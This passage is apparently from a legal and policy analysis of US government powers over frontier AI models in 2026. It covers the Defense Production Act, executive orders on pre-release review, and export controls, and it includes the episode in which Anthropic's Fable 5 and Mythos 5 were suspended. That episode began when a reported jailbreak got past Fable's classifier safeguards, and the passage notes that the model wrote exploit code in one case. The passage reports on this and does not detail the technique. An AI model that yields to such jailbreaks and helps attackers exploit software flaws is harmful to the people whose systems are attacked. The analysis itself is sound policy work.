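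| CAISI agreement | Hands-on access to a model | No legal penalty |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with a covered frontier model | No penalty in the order |
| September 2026 accord | Promises about how companies police themselves | No statute compels a company to join |

### What counts as national defense

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles remain in force. Title I lets the president give government orders priority, and Title III lets the president fund new production. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including the power to obtain information.

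All of them depend on the term "national defense", which Congress has repeatedly widened. The definition now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Past administrations have used the act for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In April 2026, Trump found that natural gas pipelines and storage were essential to national defense. By October, DPA money was going to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). One Senate bill would add housing to the definition.

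A model that can break into a power company's network easily fits this definition because it threatens critical infrastructure. A model that helps someone make a pathogen probably fits too, under emergency preparedness. The interagency committee that coordinates the act's use has taken a similar view of Title I. Its guidance, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, covers cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics.

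Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the breadth of the definition and describes a wartime law that has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under both parties. Grabow mainly criticizes subsidies, but an AI company could make the same point in court. If almost anything counts as "national defense", a judge may doubt that Congress meant to grant so much power with those two words, and may examine more closely the specific section the government relies on.

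### Whether the act is in force

The DPA has always had an expiry date. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, but has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The recent sequence is as follows:

- September 30, 2025: The main provisions expired.
- November 2025: Congress revived them until January 30, 2026.
- December 2025: The annual defense authorization act extended them to September 30, 2026.
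- September 2, 2026: A stopgap spending law moved the date to December 11, 2026.

The Congressional Record (2026) contains the official text of the stopgap law. Section 2004 replaces one date in section 717(a) of the DPA with the other. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) gives the date of signing. As of early December 2026, the DPA is in force, but most of it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

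A few provisions never expire, including section 708, which lets companies cooperate under agreements the president has approved. Section 705 is not among them. If the act lapsed, companies could still agree to share safety information, but the government would have a much weaker claim to demand it.

The government might still have some claim to the power to collect information after the act lapses. Section 705 gives the president its powers while the act is in effect and for two years afterward, so government lawyers could argue that this power continues after the others expire. A company would answer that the expiry clause lists its exceptions and section 705 is not among them. It could add that the section exists to help administer the act, and that little is left to administer after a lapse. Officials who expect to need the power would do better to issue their demand while the act is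 clearly in force.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would renew the expiring provisions for longer, until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would widen the definition of national defense again, with an emphasis on public health. It would also help the officials who administer the act collect information, notably about how other agencies plan to use the act. That would improve coordination within the government but would not give officials or anyone else more information about AI models.

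### What section 705 lets the government demand

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The president can require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, premises and property. President Barack Obama delegated this power to the secretary of commerce in Executive Order 13603, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security exercises it.

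BIS has mostly used the section to survey industries. It picks an industry that matters to defense, sends companies in that industry a mandatory questionnaire, and assesses the industry's strengths and weaknesses. In February 2022, for example, it completed an assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology. The Institute for Law & AI found that BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

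Before a survey goes out, an official has to define its scope and purpose, and the government has to be satisfied that it can't get adequate data from another agency. The second requirement matters more for AI than it did for most industries. If a developer already gives its test results to CAISI under a voluntary agreement, its lawyers could argue that Commerce should ask CAISI first, and Commerce would need to show what was missing from CAISI's data.

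The government can take a company that refuses to court, and a person who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the prospect of prison seriously. Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, however, and a company with a plausible legal objection would ask a judge to rule on it first.

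No court has decided whether BIS can use section 705 to run its own tests on an AI model. The argument in favor is that the statute allows inspection of property, a model is a company's property, and the only useful way to inspect a model is to run it. The argument against is that Congress had factories and ledgers in mind, and that inspecting a warehouse doesn't usually include operating its machinery for a month to see what it can do. A president who relied on the broader reading would probably face a lawsuit that wouldn't be resolved before the model's scheduled release.

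### The 2023 order on large training runs

President Biden made the most ambitious use of this power so far. In Executive Order 14110, he gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to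 refuse dangerous requests.

Companies had to report on three subjects, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

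Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The order didn't require a company to run any particular test, so a careless developer might have had little to report. The section also didn't give officials access to the models.

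Because "dual-use foundation model" is hard to apply before a model exists, Biden also set interim thresholds based on computing power:

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Trained with more than 10^23 operations |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with networking above 100 gigabits per second |

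An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialized models of DNA or proteins can be small. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, but at 40 percent of it, training would take about 29 days. The duty to report clusters therefore covered roughly those that could train a reportable model in a month. Owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

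Commerce began collecting reports by January 29, 2024, around the end of the 90-day period, and announced this on social media. As of early 2024, it had published neither the questions nor a rule.

In September 2024, BIS proposed to make the arrangement permanent by adding it to its regulations on industry surveys. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of any large training run or cluster they planned within the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second.

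### Was it lawful?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists said the order stretched the DPA too far. One complaint was that the act concerns production, and Biden was using it for oversight. Another was that AI presented no national emergency.

The Institute for Law & AI considered both arguments legally dubious, and it seems right. A reporting duty restricts nothing, since a company that had filed its report could carry on training. Section 705 doesn't require a declared emergency, and BIS has surveyed industries outside crises for decades. Biden's lawyers had also anticipated the complaint about production, and presented the duty as a matter of supply, a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That is a little contrived, but not absurd, because if the military comes to depend on a model, it has an interest in knowing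 whether the model is reliable and whether a foreign intelligence service has stolen it.

The objection to open-ended reporting in peacetime is stronger. Past surveys each covered an industry once, while Biden wanted reports to continue indefinitely. According to the institute, President George H.W. Bush, who signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, worried that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark doesn't bind courts, but it suggests that his lawyers considered even ordinary surveys close to improper.

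Defenders can reply that the text allows the president to "require reports" without limiting them to one, and that a single report is soon useless when the industry releases a new frontier model every few months. That argument is reasonable for AI, but the same reading would allow permanent supervision of any industry connected with national defense. Because the definition of national defense already includes energy, this would cover a large part of the economy. A judge might reasonably want clearer language from Congress.

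Nobody had sued over the duty when the institute examined it in 2024. Trump rescinded the whole order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished its rule, which left the legal question open. A single survey of the frontier developers, with a defined purpose and an end date, would have the strongest legal basis, and BIS could repeat it as conditions changed. A standing duty to report is arguable, and compulsory government testing under section 705 is the most doubtful of the three.

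Rescinding the order ended Biden's instructions to Commerce but did not change section 705 or the older delegation to the secretary. While the DPA is in force, a president can tell Commerce to ask companies whether they are training very large models, without going to Congress.

### Cloud customers and industry studies

A foreign company can train a model without owning a data center by renting computing power from an American cloud provider, perhaps through a reseller abroad, and the provider may not know who the customer is. Biden addressed this in the same order, but under IEEPA rather than the DPA, relying on a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

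Biden ordered Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Under the order, resellers would record customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email and telephone details, and the IP addresses they logged in from. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024, but it had not taken effect when Trump rescinded the order a year later.

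Trump ordered Commerce to write customer-identity rules for cloud providers in Executive Order 13984, issued on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. Part of the legal basis for such rules therefore survived the rescission of Biden's order, and a president could resume the project from there. The rules would be most useful for detecting a hostile government renting chips it could not buy, but they would reveal nothing about an American developer training a model in its own data center.

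Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order American companies to file written answers about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking any law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies tested them for harm to children. A company that ignores an order risks a lawsuit and a fine for each day it is late.

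Unlike section 705, this power has no expiry date. But the FTC's business is competition and consumer protection, so it could more easily justify asking how a developer checks that a model is safe for customers than how the developer protects its weights from spies. The FTC would also get written answers, not access to a model. The process can be slow, too. FTC staff published their report on the partnerships a year after the orders went out.

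There is also some doubt about whether the president or the FTC decides. Congress set up the FTC as an independent commission, and Biden's order defined "agencies" to exclude independent regulators and only encouraged them to help. Trump has been less hesitant, and the FTC's chairman sits on his AI task force.

### Testing by agreement

Companies have let the government test unreleased models since 2024. In August of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. Later that year, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

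Under these agreements, government testers can question a model directly rather than read the company's account of its own tests, an option that section 705 may not provide. Their questions can include classified ones that they would never show the company. They can also tell the developer about any problems they find while there is still time to fix them.

A company that declines to sign breaks no law, and CAISI has no power to delay a release. Companies still have reasons to take part, because they get free help from people with access to secret intelligence about weapons and hacking, and they can tell customers that the government has looked at the product. The arrangement is weakest when a developer suspects that the tests will go badly and has a competitor a few weeks behind, which is also when testing matters most.

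Section 708 of the DPA lets the president approve a voluntary agreement among companies, and gives anyone who acts under it a defense against antitrust suits. The government could use this provision more than it does. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers might use such an agreement to warn one another about dangerous capabilities, follow common safety standards, or even set how fast they increase the size of training runs. Without the defense, rivals who agreed to slow down together would risk an antitrust case.

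### Executive Order 14409, section by section

Trump signed the order that now governs pre-release review on June 2, 2026. Only one of its five sections deals with access to models.

Section 1 sets out a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector" and criticizes burdensome regulation. Section 2 covers computer defense. Besides the directives and the vulnerability clearinghouse, it has the budget office look for grant money that could support AI tools for finding software flaws, and the personnel office expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Section 4 covers prosecutions, and section 5 contains the usual legal provisos.

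Section 3 is the part that matters to developers. Section 3(a) sets up the classified cyber benchmark and has the NSA designate covered frontier models. Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model crossed the threshold without learning exactly where the threshold is.

The order differs from Biden's, which set thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Companies can estimate that before training starts, so the 2023 thresholds could alert the government to a model months before it existed. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though. The NSA's benchmark measures something much closer to the danger itself, but it can't be used until the model exists. Biden's definition was also broader, covering biological risk and loss of control.

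Section 3(b) describes what a developer can do under the voluntary framework:

- It can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

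The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on October 1 and to everyone else on November 15. The government could get access on September 1, before the banks and software companies, which would give officials a chance to influence who else sees the model. The public release would come 75 days after the government first got access. The order leaves unclear how the period would work for a company that skipped the trusted partners and went straight to the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still be within the framework.

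The order calls for protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak or steal a model. These matter because each new place that holds a copy of a model is another place it could be stolen from. But under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under it if an official mishandled a model. The developer would have to rely on a separate agreement or on general laws, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets.

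The order also gives the government no power to respond to a bad result by delaying a release, requiring a safeguard or insisting on more time. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Designation as a covered frontier model has no legal consequence of its own for the developer. If the review found something alarming and the company still intended to release the model, officials would have to persuade the company or find authority in another law.

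A developer can decline at any stage, and the government, like any customer, can then only wait for the release and test the public version. That may be too late for a model that finds software vulnerabilities, since attackers get it on the same day. But a developer deciding whether to decline has to consider that it may later want an export license or a federal contract from the same government. Critics see this as a de facto licensing system. Their argument depends on how the administration has used its other powers.

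### The framework nobody outside has read

Officials had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to design the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it, or when companies would begin using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the order as asking companies to share previews of powerful models before public release, which simplifies section 3(b).

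Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could use a published threshold to score just below it, and attackers could learn from published test questions which skills the NSA considers dangerous. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker. A start-up without contacts in Washington needs to know whom to call, how long the review takes, and what it must hand over. Members of Congress need the same information to judge whether the voluntary system works. Officials can also change unpublished terms easily, and an official who tightened them for one company would face few questions from outside.

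Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might have to choose between the American review and early testing by allies, such as the 2024 joint tests with Britain. The United States would then lose a second opinion from some of the world's most experienced testers. If it doesn't, officials have to decide how much of what they learn about a model they can share with an ally testing the same one.

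### The September accord and the new name for AI

In September 2026 the administration also reached an accord with the heads of AI companies on internal controls, auditors and board committees. A 30-day review covers one model at one moment, while an auditor inside the company can check who is able to copy the weights, whether staff followed the company's safety rules, and whether anyone told the board about a worrying test. Much of what went wrong in past corporate scandals involved similar internal failures, which outsiders discovered only later.

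How much the government learns from audits and board oversight depends on who receives the findings. An auditor normally reports to the company that pays for the audit, and a board committee answers to shareholders. Officials may not hear about a problem until it becomes public, unless the company has promised to pass on serious findings or a law such as section 705 compels it to.

An agreement between a president and a group of executives can't create a legal duty, so a company that never joined the accord owes nothing under it. A company that joined and then broke its word might face action from the FTC, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers and has often done so when a company broke a public promise about privacy or security. The promise would have to be specific. A promise that an outside auditor will check access to model weights every year is much easier to enforce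 than one to "maintain strong internal controls."

On September 29, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". The order explains CAISI's new name but doesn't expand its powers. An executive order also can't change the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress put in the U.S. Code, so the existing statutes apply to the same systems as before. However, a search of federal documents for "artificial intelligence" may now miss the newest ones.

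## Powers to restrict who may use a model

Export control law is the strongest tool a president now has for keeping a frontier model away from particular users. It requires no declared emergency, and the Commerce Department can apply it to a single company within a day. In June 2026 Commerce used it against Anthropic, which then switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. But the law applies only to foreign users, and many lawyers doubt that it covers people who merely use a model over the internet.

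### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill, authorizes the Commerce Department to regulate exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the other main powers the act grants. BIS can list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, restrict what goes to them, and take any other necessary action that no law prohibits. It can also issue rules without advance notice or public comment.

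The act also exempts BIS from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can't ask a court to set aside a control merely because it was unreasonable. The company has to argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

BIS's detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, contain several tools that officials might use on a model:

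- The control list describes goods, software and technology in technical terms and gives each a classification number. An exporter checks the number against the destination to see whether it needs a license. In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS created number 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the number on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The list no longer has an entry for model weights.
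- End-use and end-user rules can require a license even for an item that could otherwise go to the same country freely. For example, an exporter that knows its customer is a Chinese military-intelligence agency needs a license to send it anything the regulations cover.
- Limits on US persons apply to people rather than items. Americans need a license to support foreign weapons programs or certain military-intelligence agencies, and "support" includes performing a service. These limits would fit an American company that knowingly let a Russian military-intelligence unit query its model, whether or not a query is an export. They would not justify cutting off ordinary foreign customers.
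- "Is informed" letters can require a license even if the company had no reason to suspect its customers. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*. Those letters named particular customers.

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal sign-off from those departments. Skipping that review saves time, but fewer people check the letter before the company receives it.

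### When showing something counts as exporting it

If an American lab shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in California, export regulations treat this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents, so an engineer with a green card could see the same code without a license.

The deemed export rule is hard to apply to AI because it requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who can copy a model's weights has probably received such a release. An ordinary user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone doesn't release technology. The definition of deemed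 exports also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said that customers who use software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, have not received an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

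In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of covered technology. A company could cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. Government lawyers could answer that Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt about an existing power. The bill and BIS's own opinions together give a company a good argument, though the bill doesn't settle the question.

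### Published software and open-weight models

The regulations do not apply to unclassified software or technology that is "published", meaning that it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. Once a developer has posted a model's weights on a public website, BIS can't require foreigners to have a license to download them. The 2025 control on weights likewise covered only closed models.

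A developer that is about to post its weights has a less secure position. BIS could send it a letter requiring a license before any foreign person receives the weights, and posting them online would give them to everyone. The developer would reply that posting the weights makes them published and therefore exempt. BIS might then narrow the exemption, since it is in BIS's own regulations and ECRA doesn't require the agency to take comments first. A free-speech lawsuit would almost certainly follow.

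Open-weight models also limit what a control on a closed model can achieve. If a freely available model can find the same software flaws, a foreign intelligence service can download that model instead. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether unrestricted open-weight models already had the capability that worried the department. Officials should answer that question before they send a company a letter imposing a control, because if those models do have the capability, the control would mostly harm that company.

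### The shutdown of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was the public version, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that would use it to defend computer systems. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that officials had not objected.

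On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. One official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

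The models stayed up, and a letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, and for giving them to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News reports differed on its reasoning. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, said he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The likeliest explanation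 is that the letter named the risk but gave no evidence for it, which is also how Anthropic described it.

The letter restricted only foreign persons, a category that excludes U.S. citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

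Export control law gives Commerce no power over American users. Commerce could use it to take a model off the American market only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were American. A developer that had verified its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, including any criminals who knew the jailbreak. Officials can't rely on export controls to stop all use of a dangerous model again, especially if developers respond to the June letter by starting to verify nationality.

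The controls also covered foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting foreign staff might keep some of the researchers who could fix a model from working on it.

### Did the law cover it?

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave a finding of such a risk some factual basis. The weakness is that the section concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter required licenses for foreigners from every country, including Canadian banks and British hospitals.

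The other provision is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The section also sets out a process for identifying such technologies, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed its requirements for interagency review and public notice.

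A court would also have to decide what Anthropic was exporting. Lawyers have discussed at least three answers:

- Weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology. But they stay on the servers when a customer uses Fable, so this theory would cover employees who handle the weights and hardly anyone else.
- A model's answers might count if they contain information needed to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as hacking tools. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. However, the letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and it didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone develop.
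- Access itself would justify the whole letter, but it conflicts with BIS's earlier opinions. Commerce could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But if the chance of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every question to a chatbot one.

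The department's position was therefore quite strong on foreign staff who could copy the weights but weak on customers. The department might have done better with a letter naming particular foreign users, although Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the letter went beyond what Congress had authorized. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts generally don't decide disputes that are already over, so the withdrawal makes a ruling less likely. Commerce could also send another developer a similar letter without having defended the first one.

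The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since controlled the remote use of chips more carefully. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing significant computing power to firms based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule covers the export of the chips themselves, so BIS doesn't have to claim that renting them out over the internet is an export. BIS can't use this approach for a closed model whose weights never leave the United States.

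The remote access rule also shows that the NSC can shape export controls despite its small formal role in AI security. The Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic disputed the finding on the evening it received the letter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

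Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers met with officials almost daily. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, he sent a second letter removing the license requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30, he withdrew the June 12 controls on both models in a post on X (quoted in FOX Business, *Trump administration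 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable became available to the public again on July 1, after about 19 days. Mythos remained available only to selected organizations, as Anthropic had always intended.

Anthropic also made new promises to the government. It would expand early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also report serious jailbreaks promptly and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick's second letter mentioned a commitment to work on standards and releases. Neither document says that the promises were a condition of lifting the controls, but other developers could easily conclude that cooperation had helped to get them lifted.

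### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6. OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners. A source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

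Neither White House office could have ordered OpenAI to do this. But Commerce had just shown what it could do, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI announced the limited preview on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited preview and that it had told the government who the partners were. It objected to making such a process the long-term default because this would keep the best tools from many users, including people who defend computer systems.

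Both sides could cite OpenAI's test results. On one benchmark of hacking ability, the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with an earlier preview of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. In tests on two web browsers, however, Sol found bugs but didn't build a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

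CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. A White House official disputed the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But OpenAI also said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

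### Is this licensing?

De facto licensing means government approval that companies treat as required although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this describes the American system after June 2026, and that the pre-release review is voluntary "in name only". According to the paper, no single step created a licensing regime, but the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. The paper also argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to other AI companies.

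The administration replies first that the executive order disclaims mandatory licensing. Officials present the letter to Anthropic as a response to one company's conduct, which they have called reckless. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic hadn't taken seriously requests to fix the problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

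Other official statements support the critics. An administration official told Axios in June that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the executive order. If the head of an agency says this publicly, a company's lawyers will treat the review as close to mandatory.

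"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how the most capable models reached the public in the summer of 2026, though not of a permanent system. The government has not penalized a company simply for declining the review, and a developer might still release a powerful model without it and face no consequences. Whether the controls were justified is a separate question, since someone could support licensing dangerous models and object only to how this administration did it.

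The June 12 letter can be defended on the grounds that officials had reports from several companies that a public model could help people break into computers, and had no quick way to know how bad the problem was. Waiting for certainty might have given attackers a weekend to use the model. The temporary controls also led to a fix in less than three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

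The case against it rests on the jailbreak. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. On June 30 Anthropic disclosed something it had not mentioned on June 12, that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could also write that code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that all software has flaws that need patching and that this is not a national security crisis.

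Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it compared, so others could check part of its work. The government has not released comparable evidence. Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, and that CAISI was the part of Commerce that did such assessments. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks too minor to justify cutting off every foreign user, though classified findings could change that.

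Critics also worry about favoritism. Officials said at the time that they did not plan similar controls on other companies' models. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other. Nothing like that has happened, but no public rule would prevent or reveal it.

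*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers perhaps the most convincing reading. It suggests that officials were attempting a safety intervention and used export controls because they had no other tool ready, so the focus on foreigners was a side effect. That would explain why a letter about foreign spies resulted in a better filter for all users.

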